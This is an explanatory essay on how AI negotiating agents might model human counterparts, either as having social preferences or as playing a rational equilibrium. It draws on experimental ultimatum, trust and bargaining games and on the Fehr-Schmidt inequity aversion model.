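# Should AI agents model people as having social preferences or as playing a rational equilibrium?

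## The question and the games used to study it

An AI agent that negotiates with a person has to predict what that person will do. Suppose the agent has 100 points, which an experimenter will convert into money, and must offer some of them to a stranger. If the stranger accepts, they divide the points as offered, and if the stranger refuses, both get nothing. A stranger who cares only about money will take 1 point over none, so an agent that expects this offers 1 and keeps 99. But many people reject small offers because they dislike the split, and the agent might do better by offering them 40.

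Since 1982, when Werner Güth and two co-authors ran this game with real participants, economists have argued over which description fits people. According to Carpenter's dictionary entry *social preferences*, some researchers at first attributed the results to simple error, but evidence from many other games made that hard to believe. Designers of negotiating software face the same question. *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026) reports that the field has historically relied on heuristics and game-theoretic models, and has recently added language models to choose offers and infer what an opponent wants. In *Human-Agent Decision-making*, Kraus (2016) examined a series of agents that interact with people to ask whether game theory can guide such agents at all.

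An agent's counterpart model is its prediction of how the person it is interacting with will act. The competing models come from game theory, and stating them exactly requires a few of its terms.

### Terms from game theory

A game, roughly as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines it, is a situation in which at least one party can do well only by anticipating how others will respond. A player's strategy is a complete plan, with a move for every point at which the player might have to act. In the 100-point game, the responder's strategy is therefore a list of which offers to accept and which to refuse, even though the responder will receive only one offer.

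Here, a payoff is what a player receives in points or money, and utility is a number for how much the player values the whole outcome. Many textbooks use the two words interchangeably, which is harmless unless a player prefers getting 0 points to getting 20. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* states that the consequences players evaluate can include winning or feeling guilt as well as money. For some purposes, utilities only need to rank the outcomes. When outcomes depend on chance, the sizes of the utilities matter too, because the player has to average them over the possible outcomes.

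A best reply is a strategy that gives a player the highest utility against the other players' given strategies. Strategies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best reply to the others, so no player gains by changing strategy alone.

A Nash equilibrium can rest on an empty threat. Suppose both players care only about money, the responder plans to refuse any offer below 50, and the proposer offers 50. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, because a lower offer would earn the proposer nothing and the responder can get no more than 50 from an offer of 50. But if offered 10, the responder would accept, since refusing would earn nothing. Subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such plans by requiring strategies to be best replies at every point of the game, including points that play never reaches.

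In a game where players take turns and see each other's moves, this equilibrium can be found by backward induction. This method works out the last player's best choice in each possible situation, then the previous player's best choice given those responses. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive offer, so the proposer offers 1. (The responder is indifferent between accepting and rejecting 0, so the proposer can offer 0 if the responder would accept it.) This is the money-maximising equilibrium, which is what people usually mean when they call a way of playing "rational".

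### Five games

The 100-point game is the **ultimatum game**. The smallest share that a responder will accept is that person's acceptance threshold.

In the **dictator game**, one player divides the money and the other cannot refuse the split. Experimenters devised it because a generous offer in the ultimatum game could have either of two motives. Carpenter points out that the proposer may like equal splits, or may be selfish and expect a low offer to be rejected. A selfish dictator doesn't face that risk and gives nothing. *Social Preferences*, a review by Fehr and Charness (2024), reports that dictators typically give away about 20% of the money on average, while ultimatum responders end up with roughly 40%. Ultimatum offers therefore seem to reflect both generosity and caution about rejection, in proportions that vary with who is playing. Carpenter reports that among participants who are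 not students, behaviour in the two games is often indistinguishable.

In the **trust game**, one player decides whether to entrust money to another. In the original version, the first mover can send any amount, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second mover returns as much or as little as they like. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) uses a simpler version in which each player has two choices. The first mover can stop, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second mover, who then picks either 70 points each or 100 for themselves and 0 for the first mover.

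The **prisoner's dilemma** uses the same numbers, but both players choose at once and neither sees the other's choice. The row player's payoff comes first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 70, 70 | 0, 100 |
| **Defect** | 100, 0 | 30, 30 |

Defecting earns a player more whatever the other does: 100 instead of 70 if the other cooperates, and 30 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two players who both reason this way get 30 each, when they could have had 70 each by cooperating. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) gives a traffic version. Two cars meet where a broken-down truck has narrowed the road. If both slow down, they pass each other safely. Each driver would rather push through while the other brakes, but if both try, both have to stop.

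A **public goods game** creates the same conflict in a group. Suppose four players have 20 tokens each, which they can keep or put into a common project. The experimenter multiplies the total contributed by 1.6 and divides it equally, so each token contributed returns 0.4 to every member, including the contributor. Each player ends with 32 tokens if all four contribute everything and 20 if nobody contributes. If three contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the free rider ends with 44 and the others with 24 each. A player loses 0.6 tokens for each token contributed, whatever the others do, so a player who cares only about money contributes nothing.

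Researchers who want to measure preferences usually have strangers play such games once, anonymously and for real money. Fehr and Charness explain that this prevents people from being kind for the sake of a reputation or a later favour. Returning favours in order to earn more in later rounds is called strategic reciprocity, and a purely selfish person will do it. Single anonymous games rule this out, but they also leave out much of what real relationships consist of, which an agent that deals with the same customer every month should take into account.

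### What people want and how they reason

Whether people have social preferences or play a rational equilibrium is two questions. The first is whether people want only money or also care about what others receive, intend or expect. The second is how they reason, and in particular whether they think the game through to an equilibrium or stop earlier.

Fehr and Charness define social preferences using utility functions. Let $\pi_i$ be player $i$'s payoff and $\pi_j$ be the payoff of another player $j$. A selfish player's utility, $U_i(\pi_i)$, depends only on their own payoff. A player with social preferences has utility $U_i(\pi_i, \pi_j)$, so a change in $j$'s payoff can matter to them even when their own stays the same. Such a player will sometimes give up money to help or hurt another player.

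Level-k reasoning is the best-known alternative to equilibrium as an account of how people reason in games, and *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior* (2018) defines it exactly. A level-0 player acts without reasoning about the opponent, a level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level 1, and so on. This reasoning ends after a finite number of steps, whereas in a Nash equilibrium the players' strategies must all be best replies to one another. People do not all stop at the same step, and *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) accounts for the spread of human play by a mixture of levels. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013) compares models that include other departures from full reasoning. One is quantal response equilibrium, in which players usually pick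 the best reply but sometimes err, and errors that lose them more payoff are rarer.

Either answer about what people want is compatible with either answer about how they reason. All four combinations are possible in the trust game if being "fair" means preferring payoffs of (70, 70) to (0, 100) as second mover, and if a player who reasons only one step assumes the opponent picks at random.

| | Cares only about money | Also cares about fairness |
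|---|---|---|
| **Equilibrium reasoning** | The second mover would take 100. The first mover foresees this and stops. | The second mover would choose 70 each. The first mover knows this and trusts. |
| **One step of reasoning** | The second mover would take 100. The first mover expects a coin flip between 70 and 0, which averages 35, and trusts. | The second mover would choose 70 each. The first mover trusts, unless the prospect of (0, 100) is too unpleasant. |

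The lower left cell shows that cooperation doesn't always come from fairness. That first mover is selfish but trusts because trusting yields 35 points on average and stopping yields 30. In the lower right cell, fairness can lead the first mover to stop. Suppose this person values equal outcomes at their face value in points, but minds ending with 0 against 100 as much as losing more than 10 points. Trusting is then worth the average of 70 and a number below −10, which is less than 30. The second mover's choice is easier to interpret because the second mover has nothing left to predict. Anyone who understands the rules and picks (70, 70) is giving up 30 points for something other than money.

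Researchers treat the two departures as separate findings. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025), in its survey of human play, attributes non-equilibrium choices in guessing games to limited steps of thinking, and sacrifices of money to a concern for fairness or reciprocity. Carpenter distinguishes a theory that fails because an assumption is false from one that fails because its logic is flawed, and holds that the false assumption here is selfishness. Gintis (2005) takes a similar view in *Behavioral Game Theory and Contemporary Economic Theory*, arguing that the experiments do not refute the idea that people maximise something subject to constraints, but do refute the idea that a rational person must be self-regarding.

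Most models of social preferences follow that advice by keeping equilibrium reasoning and changing only the utilities. In the earlier example, the responder's threat to refuse anything below 50 was empty because we assumed that only money counts. If the responder would rather both players get nothing than the proposer get 90 and the responder 10, refusing 10 is a best reply when the offer arrives, and by backward induction the proposer should offer more. Social preferences are therefore compatible with equilibrium, and the model they compete with is the equilibrium in which players maximise their own money. Preferences about kindness or guilt complicate the method because utility then depends on what players believe about each other as well as on who gets what, so an equilibrium has to specify those beliefs too.

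An old objection to changing utilities is that if a modeller may add anything to the utility function, any behaviour can be called "rational" after the fact, so the theory explains nothing. This is a practical problem for an AI agent, because a model that fits any response cannot help it choose an offer. A useful social-preference model has to fix a few parameters in advance and then predict new choices correctly, ideally in a different game.

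### The agent's own objective

An agent's objective, such as earning the most points for itself or splitting them equally, is a separate design decision from its counterpart model, which is how it expects people to behave. The two need not resemble each other. The selfish but astute proposer described earlier, for example, wants only money but offers half because they believe that responders insist on fairness.

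In the trust game, an agent that wants to maximize its money and expects a fair partner will trust, because it expects to get 70 by trusting and 30 by stopping. An agent that wants equality and expects a selfish partner will stop, because (30, 30) is equal and (0, 100) is not. An observer who saw only these two moves might well think the selfish agent was the nicer one. It is similarly hard to infer people's motives from how they bargain. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that people were strikingly unwilling to drive hard bargains with anonymous strangers, and suggests that they may have expected unfair offers to fail.

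Designers can vary an agent's objective. *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) selected agents for being competitive, contributing to joint welfare or avoiding inequality, and had people negotiate with each kind.

### Choosing an offer

Once the counterpart model and the objective are in place, the choice of an offer is arithmetic. Let $x$ be the number of points offered out of 100, $p(x)$ the probability that the person accepts, and $d$ the agent's fallback, meaning what it gets after a refusal. An agent whose objective is points should choose the $x$ that maximises

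$$p(x)\,(100 - x) + (1 - p(x))\,d.$$

This is the chance of acceptance times the gain, plus the chance of refusal times the fallback. An agent with a different objective replaces $100-x$ and $d$ with its own valuation of each outcome. The agent's model of its counterpart affects only $p(x)$. For a responder who cares only about money, $p(1)$ is 1 and the best offer is 1. For real people, the agent has to estimate $p(x)$. It can derive the estimate from a theory of preferences or learn it from past negotiations, as some of the agents that Kraus describes do.

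Suppose the chances of acceptance are those in the second column below. They are invented, but not outlandish.

| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Average for the agent, fallback 0 | Average for the agent, fallback 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.0 | 33.5 |
| 10 | 20% | 18.0 | 42.0 |
| 20 | 45% | 36.0 | 52.5 |
| 30 | 70% | 49.0 | **58.0** |
| 40 | 90% | **54.0** | 57.0 |
| 50 | 98% | 49.0 | 49.6 |

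If the agent gets nothing when its offer is refused, it should offer 40. If it wrongly assumes the person is a money-maximiser and offers 1, it averages 5 points instead of 54. If it offers 40 to someone who would have accepted 1, it gets 39 points fewer than it could have. With a fallback of 30, the agent loses less when refused, so its best offer falls to 30. This assumes that acceptance rates stay the same, but they may not, because a person who knows the agent will still get 30 after a refusal has less reason to punish it by refusing.

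The first mover can use the same calculation to decide whether to trust. If the second mover chooses (70, 70) with probability $p$, trusting earns the first mover $70p$ on average, while stopping earns a certain 30. Trusting therefore earns more on average when $p$ exceeds 3/7, or about 43%. In the experiment by Karpus and colleagues, 55 of the 73 second movers whom another human had trusted chose (70, 70). At that rate, trusting earns about 53 points on average, so even a first mover with no interest in fairness should trust.

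## What equilibrium theory predicts and where people follow it

In the money-maximising equilibrium of the ultimatum game, the proposer offers 1 point out of 100 and the responder accepts. If the responder can refuse and make a counteroffer, backward induction takes more steps and gives a less lopsided split.

### A three-round game, solved backward

Ann and Ben bargain over 100 points for up to three rounds. Ann proposes a split in round 1. If Ben refuses, he proposes one in round 2, and if Ann refuses that, she makes a last proposal in round 3. If Ben refuses again, both get nothing. Each round of delay multiplies the value of a point by a discount factor, which is 0.6 for Ann and 0.4 for Ben. Both players care only about their own points, and both know all of this.

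- Round 3 is an ultimatum game. Ann asks for all 100, and Ben, who gets nothing either way, accepts. (If she has to offer him 1 point to be sure, the figures below barely change.)
- In round 2, Ann can refuse and collect 100 a round later, which is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60 to her now. Ben therefore has to offer her 60, and he keeps 40.
- In round 1, Ben can refuse and collect 40 a round later, which is worth 0.4 × 40 = 16 to him now. Ann offers him 16 and keeps 84.

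Ben accepts at once. If Ann offered him 15, he would refuse, and she would get 60 points a round later, which are worth only 36 to her now.

If the two swapped discount factors, Ben would accept no less than 36. If there were no round 3, Ben could demand all 100 in round 2, which is worth 40 to him in round 1, so Ann would have to offer 40. Changes in the rules should therefore change the split a lot, and experimenters can test this even if nobody matches the predicted number exactly.

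### What people do instead

Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982), in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*, had 21 proposers divide small sums of German marks. Falk reports in *Experimental and behavioral economics* that the average offer was 37% and that the most common offer was half, made by seven of the 21. When experienced participants played a week later, proposers moved toward the equilibrium. The average offer fell to 32% and only two offered half, but responders rejected five of the 21 offers, so those five proposers earned nothing.

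Later experiments produced similar results. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2004), in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found an average offer of 40% and a refusal rate of 16%. Proposers offered a smaller share when the sum was larger or when they had experience, and responders refused less often when the sum was larger. Larger sums and experience therefore move people toward the equilibrium, but the average offer of 40% is still far above the predicted offer of about 1%.

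*More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) reports that responders almost always accept offers of 40% to 50%, while acceptance falls quickly toward zero for offers below 20%. At those rates, a proposer who wants only money does best by offering about 40% or half. Some participants use backward induction instead, and the paper reports that they fail to get a deal more often than not.

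The refusals are harder to reconcile with selfishness than the offers are. They also can't be explained by a desire for a large total payoff. That desire may explain why someone cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma, but a responder who refuses 10 points out of 100 reduces the total to zero.

But people don't always consider an equal split the fair one. Güth and Kocher describe experiments by Güth and Tietz in which participants bid at auction for the roles of proposer and responder, and proposers paid about twice as much as responders. Hardly anyone then split the money equally, and responders got around a third. People seem to accept a proposer's advantage more readily if the proposer has paid for it.

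Bargaining over several rounds tests more of the theory's predictions, and most of them fail. Ochs and Roth (1989), in *An Experimental Study of Sequential Bargaining*, had people make alternating offers over money that shrank with delay. Whoever moved first did somewhat better, whether or not the equilibrium gave the first mover an advantage. Heggedal and McKay, in *Discounting in finite time bargaining experiments*, report that the splits didn't respond to the discount factors or the number of rounds, although the theory predicts that both should affect them.

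Ochs and Roth also noticed people refusing an offer and then making a counteroffer that would give them less money. In Ann and Ben's game, Ben would be doing this if he refused 30 points and then asked for 60 in round 2, when 60 points are worth only 24 to him. If he wanted only money and planned to ask for 60, he would have taken the 30. Ochs and Roth concluded that money did not measure these bargainers' utility. Some of them may have misjudged what delay would cost, but that seems less likely to explain all the cases when so many people did it.

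Zwick and Mak, in *Gaming with Fairness*, describe another experiment, by Weg and co-authors, in which the average final offers ran in the opposite order to the equilibrium prediction. The first mover should have received 91% of the money when more patient than the opponent, 60% when equally patient and 18% when less patient. A model in which the players aim for equal earnings fitted the results well, which makes sense if people compensate whoever loses more through delay.

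### Games in which people do play the equilibrium

The same theory predicts behavior very well in some other games, including ones with extremely unequal equilibria. The clearest comparison is a market game that Roth and three co-authors ran in 1991 alongside the ultimatum game in Israel, Japan, Slovenia and the United States. Several buyers, usually nine, each offered a price for an object worth 1,000 tokens to any of them and nothing to the seller, who could accept or reject the highest offer. If the highest offer is 900, any other buyer would gain by offering 905, which earns 95 tokens instead of none. Competition should therefore drive the price to 995 or 1,000 and leave the seller with almost everything.

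Play in the market game approached equilibrium. Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, report that by the tenth round, the share of offers at the highest feasible prices ranged from almost 40% to over 70% across countries. In the ultimatum game, which participants also played ten times against changing opponents, the most common proposal in round 1 was an equal split in all four countries. By round 10 it was still an equal split in Slovenia and the United States, while proposers in Israel most often asked for 60%. *Gift Exchange and Reciprocity* (1998) describes the market result as typical, reporting that competitive experimental markets usually reach equilibrium within a few periods, even if one side takes all the income.

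*Considerations of Fairness and Strategy* (Prasnikar and Roth, 1992) added a third game because rival explanations of bargaining behaviour made different predictions for it. In this "best shot" game, two players choose in turn how many units of a shared good to provide, and only the larger number counts. Each unit costs its provider $0.82. The first four units are worth $1.00, $0.95, $0.90 and $0.85 to each player, and a fifth is worth $0.80. If the first mover provides nothing, the second mover's best reply is to provide four units. The second mover then earns $3.70 − $3.28 = $0.42, while the first mover gets $3.70 for free.

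That is a split of nearly nine to one, and people came to accept it. Where participants knew each other's payoffs, every first mover was providing nothing before round 10, and the equilibrium was the most common outcome. The second mover could punish the first by also providing nothing, at about the same relative cost as refusing 10 points out of 100, but had little to gain from equality. In the best equal outcome, both players provide four units and earn $0.42 each, which is no more than the second mover already earns in the unequal equilibrium.

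The first mover's risks also differ between the two games. A first mover who provides four units while the other player free-rides earns $0.42, so providing nothing earns more on average as long as the second mover responds with four units more than about 11% of the time. An ultimatum proposer who could safely offer half earns more on average by demanding 90% only if the chance of acceptance is above 56%.

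Extreme splits also occur in some alternating-offer games where each round of delay costs a fixed amount. In an experiment by Rapoport and co-authors that Zwick and Mak describe, pairs bargained over 30 Israeli shekels, and in some pairs a round of delay cost one player 0.10 and the other 2.50. A weaker player who refuses an offer pays 2.50 to make a counteroffer that can gain them at most 0.10, because the stronger player would pay only that much to avoid another delay. In equilibrium, a stronger player who moves first takes the whole sum, and this is roughly what happened once players had experience.

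This pattern disappeared when Weg and Zwick let either player in such a game quit, which left both with nothing but the costs they had already run up. If players only maximise money, quitting is an empty threat, so the option should change nothing. But by the third try, when the stronger player moved first, that player got at least 80% of the money in 59% of games without the option and in none with it. Players quit in only 4 of 108 games, so the stronger players were mostly responding to the possibility that the weaker ones could quit.

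Equilibrium theory has a mixed record in constant-sum games (often called zero-sum), where every point one player wins is a point the other loses. Neither player can punish the other by destroying a joint gain, so fairness has little room to affect play. Erev and Roth (2007), in *Multi-agent learning and the descriptive value of simple models*, note that play moved quickly toward equilibrium in some of these games and stayed away from it in others. They also describe a test on ten randomly chosen constant-sum games, which compared how well models and the average of previously observed pairs of players predicted the play of a new pair. Equilibrium predicted as well as the average of 1.17 pairs, while a simple model of people learning from past payoffs predicted as well as the average of 16.7 pairs.

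In the cases where equilibrium predictions succeed, resisting an unequal outcome gets the disadvantaged player little or nothing. A buyer who bids low out of fairness loses the object to another buyer, so market bids are weak evidence of what bidders want. A bargainer who pays 25 times as much for delay as the other player can't afford a long standoff. An ultimatum responder is in a stronger position, because a refusal is final and costs a greedy proposer far more than it costs the responder. Zwick and Mak make the general point that how far agreements depart from equilibrium depends on how well the weaker side can resist exploitation.

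### Limited reasoning and noisy choices

Another possibility is that people do want money but make mistakes or don't think far enough ahead. In level-k reasoning, players at each level choose the best response to the level below. For example, in one guessing game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players pick at random and average 50, a level-1 player picks 33 and a level-2 player picks 22. In equilibrium, everyone picks 0.

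In bargaining, a player who doesn't look ahead to the end of the game can seem fair-minded. Suppose Ann looks only one round ahead and treats round 2 as the end of the game. She expects Ben to demand everything there, which would be worth 40 to him now, so she offers him 40. Her offer may look fair, but she made it because she overlooked her own last move. Neelin and co-authors found something like this in 1988 when they varied the number of rounds. The most common opening offer equalled the amount that would be left to divide in round 2. Offering that amount is the equilibrium in a two-round game but generally not in longer ones.

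Quantal response equilibrium, which *Learning and Decision Costs* describes as players making noisy best replies to one another, keeps the assumption that beliefs are correct. In the usual version, a player chooses action $a$, with expected utility $u(a)$, with probability

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\lambda u(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\lambda u(b)}},$$

where the sum runs over all available actions. The number $\lambda$ measures precision. At $\lambda = 0$ the player chooses at random, and as $\lambda$ grows, the player almost always picks the best reply. The expected utilities take into account that the other players also err.

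Both theories have trouble explaining why a responder would refuse 10 points out of 100. The responder knows the offer and moves last, so they only have to compare 10 points with 0. Any responder of level 1 or higher accepts. A level-0 responder who picks at random might refuse, but would refuse an offer of 50 just as often, and people don't.

Noise doesn't fully explain refusals either. If the responder cares only about money, the formula gives a probability of $1/(1+e^{\lambda x})$ of refusing an offer of $x$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, this responder refuses an offer of 10 about 27% of the time and an offer of 20 about 12% of the time. The formula correctly predicts that smaller offers fail more often, but for any $\lambda$ the probability of refusing a positive offer is at most one half, and real responders refuse very low offers much more often than that. Güth and Kocher similarly argue that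 if people are more likely to avoid mistakes that lose them more money, low offers should fail more often than high ones, but not nearly as often as they do.

The model also fits proposers poorly. Against such a responder, the most profitable offer is the $x$ that maximises $(100-x)/(1+e^{-\lambda x})$, which is at most 22 for any value of $\lambda$. Noisy proposers choose the most profitable offer more often than any other, so the most common offer should be at most 22, but among people it is 50. Quantal response can still describe ultimatum play well if the responder's utility includes some value for refusing an unfair offer in itself, but not otherwise.

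Where there is more to calculate, limited reasoning does explain a lot. Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002), in *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, ran a three-round bargaining game in which an equal split was $2.50 and the equilibrium offer $1.25. People offered other people $2.11 on average. They offered $1.84 to robot players that, as they knew, played the equilibrium, so neither fairness toward a person nor fear of an angry refusal gave them much reason to be generous. After instruction in backward induction, they offered the robots $1.22. Of the total drop of 89 cents, 27 came from replacing the person with a robot and 62 from the lesson, which fits the conclusion of Johnson and colleagues that limited computation caused most of the departure from equilibrium and fairness some of it. (The lesson may also have hinted at what the experimenters wanted to see.)

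Participants had to open boxes on a screen to see how much money there was to divide in each round. Those who hadn't been taught backward induction didn't look at the amounts in the order it requires, or for long enough. When trained players bargained with untrained ones, offers settled about halfway between the equilibrium and $2.11. An agent that can do backward induction therefore shouldn't assume that its counterpart can.

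People depart from equilibrium even when the stakes are high. In *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction*, Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues (2022) studied more than 40 years of the American game show *The Price Is Right*, in which contestants take turns spinning a wheel to get closest to a target without going over it. Contestants don't divide anything among themselves, so fairness is not a consideration. They still departed systematically from equilibrium, and many seemed to consider only how to beat the next contestant. A version of quantal response with limited foresight fitted their choices well. Contestants did improve over the decades.

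### Whether people learn to play equilibrium

Defenders of equilibrium look for evidence like that improvement. In 1985 Binmore, Shaked and Sutton ran a two-round game in which the money shrank to a quarter after a refusal, so the equilibrium opening offer was 25%. According to Güth and Kocher, the three researchers concluded that backward induction predicts behavior reasonably well once players have learned a little, except when the game has only one round.

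According to Zwick and Mak, Binmore and his colleagues argue that people who face an unfamiliar game fall back on an obvious compromise such as equal division. They keep using it while the results are satisfactory. With enough practice and enough money at stake, they drop it once they understand where the advantages lie, and may then call the new behaviour fair. In a 2007 experiment, participants first played against robots programmed to settle on particular outcomes, such as an equal split. When they then played each other, they started with the outcome they had learned from playing the robots and gradually moved to one of the exact Nash equilibria.

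On this account, a first-time player's fairness is a habit from ordinary life, and an agent that expected the same fairness from an experienced player would mispredict them. Repeated prisoner's dilemmas provide some support for this. Erev and Roth describe an experiment in which people who played the same partner 300 times cooperated 65% of the time in the last 50 rounds, compared with 15% for people whose partners changed at random within a group of four. The people with changing partners had learned that being kind to someone they might not meet next gained them little. The fixed pairs' cooperation could have been strategic reciprocity, so social preferences aren't needed to explain it either.

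People follow equilibrium predictions less closely in bargaining. Güth and Tietz ran two-round games in which the money either shrank to a tenth between rounds or hardly shrank at all. In both cases equilibrium theory predicted that one side would end up with only a tenth of the original sum, but that split never occurred. *Early or Late Conflict Settlement in a Variety of Games* gave participants far more practice, with 48 plays of alternating-offer games under eight sets of rules, and found no major effects of experience. Changing the rules strongly affected play, which the study attributed to norms of fairness and efficiency. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* did find that people adjusted their offers toward what paid best, but it could account for the size of the adjustments only by including a bias toward refusing inequitable offers.

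Roth and Erev suggest why practice moves people toward equilibrium in markets but not in the ultimatum game. In their model, each strategy starts with a weight, each play adds its payoff to the weight of the strategy used, and players choose strategies with more weight more often. A proposer who demands 90 out of 100 and is refused adds nothing to the weight of that demand, while a successful demand for 50 adds 50. A responder who accepts 10 adds only 10 to the weight of accepting. Proposers therefore learn to stop making low offers before responders learn to accept them, and responders then see too few low offers to learn much. Gale and co-authors, including Binmore, reached a similar conclusion with an evolutionary model.

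One version of Roth and Erev's model approaches equilibrium in the ultimatum game, but only by around the millionth round. This supports the learning defence in principle, but the defence can't help an AI agent predict people's behaviour, because nobody it meets will have played that many rounds. The model also starts from the choices people made in their first rounds, so it explains why responders keep refusing offers but not why they refused in the first place.

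People get much more practice in online marketplaces than in a laboratory, but the data are harder to interpret. *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* examined back-and-forth offers on more than 25 million eBay listings. A third of the negotiations ended in immediate agreement, as the theory predicts when each side knows what the item is worth to the other. Most of the rest ended in delay or no deal, which could also happen between selfish bargainers who were unsure of each other's valuations. A buyer who walks away from an eBay offer may resent the price or may not want the item that much, but the second explanation doesn't apply to an ultimatum responder who turns down 10 points.

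## Inequity aversion

A responder who rejects 10 points out of 100 gives up money but avoids finishing 80 points behind the proposer. Fehr and Schmidt (1999) proposed in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation* that some people are willing to pay to avoid such a gap. Their model assumes that some people are selfish and others have inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes that is usually stronger when they are behind than when they are ahead.

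### The formula

With two players, player $i$'s utility is

$$U_i = \pi_i - \alpha_i \max(\pi_j - \pi_i,\,0) - \beta_i \max(\pi_i - \pi_j,\,0).$$

The player values their own payoff $\pi_i$, but loses $\alpha_i$ for every point they are behind player $j$, or $\beta_i$ for every point they are ahead. A selfish person has $\alpha = \beta = 0$. Fehr and Schmidt assume that $\beta$ is at most $\alpha$ and less than 1.

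Someone with $\beta = 0.5$ who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a point and giving it to the other player. At $\beta = 1$ they would be willing to throw a point away just to shrink their lead, which Fehr and Schmidt consider very implausible. Fehr and Schmidt set no upper limit on $\alpha$. A person with $\alpha = 4$ who is behind will give up a point if the other player loses at least 1.25 points as a result.

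In the ultimatum game, suppose the pie is worth 1 and the proposer offers a share $s$ below one half. If the responder accepts, the proposer is ahead by $(1-s)-s = 1-2s$, so accepting is worth $s - \alpha(1-2s)$. Refusing is worth 0, since both get nothing and nobody is behind. The responder therefore accepts when

$$s \ge \frac{\alpha}{1+2\alpha}.$$

The right-hand side is the acceptance threshold. It is 20% for $\alpha = 1/3$ and 30% for $\alpha = 0.75$, and it approaches one half as $\alpha$ grows. Everyone accepts an offer of half or more, because with $\beta$ below 1 being ahead is better than having nothing.

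The other parameter, $\beta$, matters for a second mover in the trust game, who can either share, which gives each player 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first mover with 0. Sharing is worth 70 to the second mover and taking everything is worth $100 - 100\beta$, so the second mover shares when $\beta$ is at least 0.3.

The first mover's $\alpha$ matters too, because trusting risks ending up 100 points behind. In the experiment by Karpus and colleagues, about 75% of trusted second movers shared. At that rate, trusting is worth roughly $52.7 - 24.7\alpha$, so a first mover with $\alpha$ above about 0.92 prefers to stop and take 30 points. An agent that wants such a person to trust it has to offer more than a 75% chance of sharing.

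### A worked population

Fehr and Schmidt suggested a simple population that fits the results of ultimatum experiments. The table shows its four kinds of responder and, for each, what a selfish proposer earns on average by offering the least that kind will accept.

| $\alpha$ | Share of people | Acceptance threshold | Responders who accept that offer | Proposer's average share of the pie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
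| 0 | 30% | 0 | 30% | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 1/4 | 60% | 0.45 |
| 1 | 30% | 1/3 | 90% | **0.60** |
| 4 | 10% | 4/9 | 100% | 0.56 |

A selfish agent that cannot tell these people apart should offer a third (34 points in the 100-point game, since 33 is just below the threshold for $\alpha = 1$). If it could estimate each person's $\alpha$, it could offer each person the least they would accept.

The agent can't safely replace this population with its average member. The mean $\alpha$ is 0.85, which gives a threshold of about 31.5%. A person with that $\alpha$ would accept an offer of 32 points, but 40% of the actual population would refuse it, so the agent would average about 41 points instead of 59.

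Some proposers are inequity-averse as well. Fehr and Schmidt assign $\beta$ values of 0, 0.25 and 0.6 to 30%, 30% and 40% of people, whose best offers are then 1/3, 4/9 and 1/2. The average offer is 43%, close to the 40% that Oosterbeek and colleagues found across experiments. This is weak evidence for the model, because Fehr and Schmidt chose the $\beta$ values to match observed offers. Refusals are a better test, and the model fits them less well. It predicts that only people with $\alpha = 4$ who are offered 1/3 will refuse, which should happen in 3% of pairs, but the pooled experiments had a refusal rate of 16%. One possible reason is that proposers in the model know how $\alpha$ is distributed, whereas real proposers have to guess.

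The formula also predicts that responders will accept lower offers when the agent has a fallback. Suppose a refusal leaves the agent with a share $d$ of the pie and the responder with nothing. Refusing is then worth $-\alpha d$ to the responder instead of 0, and the threshold falls to $\alpha(1-d)/(1+2\alpha)$. With a fallback of 0.3, every threshold drops by 30%, and a selfish agent's best offer falls from 33% to about 23%. The thresholds fall only if the responder knows about the fallback.

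### Why fair-minded people accept unfair markets

In the market game of the previous section, several buyers bid for one object and the seller ended up with almost everything. Fehr and Schmidt prove that this is the only subgame-perfect outcome for any values of the players' $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

The reason is easiest to see with two buyers, one seller and an object worth 100 points to either buyer. With more than two players, each player compares their payoff with every other player's, and the formula divides $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by the number of other players, which is two here. Suppose both buyers have $\alpha = 4$ and $\beta = 0.6$, the most inequity-averse type in the table. Both have bid 90, so the winner will be drawn at random.

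- The winner gets 10, the seller 90 and the loser 0. Winning is worth $10 - 2 \times 80 - 0.3 \times 10 = -153$.
- Losing is worth $0 - 2 \times 90 - 2 \times 10 = -200$, so a tied bid is worth $-176.5$ on average.
- A buyer who raises the bid to 91 wins for certain, which is worth $9 - 2 \times 82 - 0.3 \times 9 = -157.7$.

Even a buyer who hates the inequality does better by raising the bid. The other buyer then has the same reason to bid 92. Neither buyer can restore equality on their own by bidding low.

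Competition among responders has a similar effect. Güth, Marchand and Rullière ran a game in which one proposer made an offer to five responders and a random draw picked one of those who accepted. By the fifth round, 71% of responders had set their acceptance threshold at zero, and the average offer had fallen to 15%. Under the model, if even one responder has $\alpha = 0$, the only equilibrium is an offer of nothing, because the others can no longer prevent an unequal outcome by refusing. With the population above, 83% of groups of five contain such a person. This was one small study, but it suggests that an agent will meet far less resistance from several people who compete with one another than from one person.

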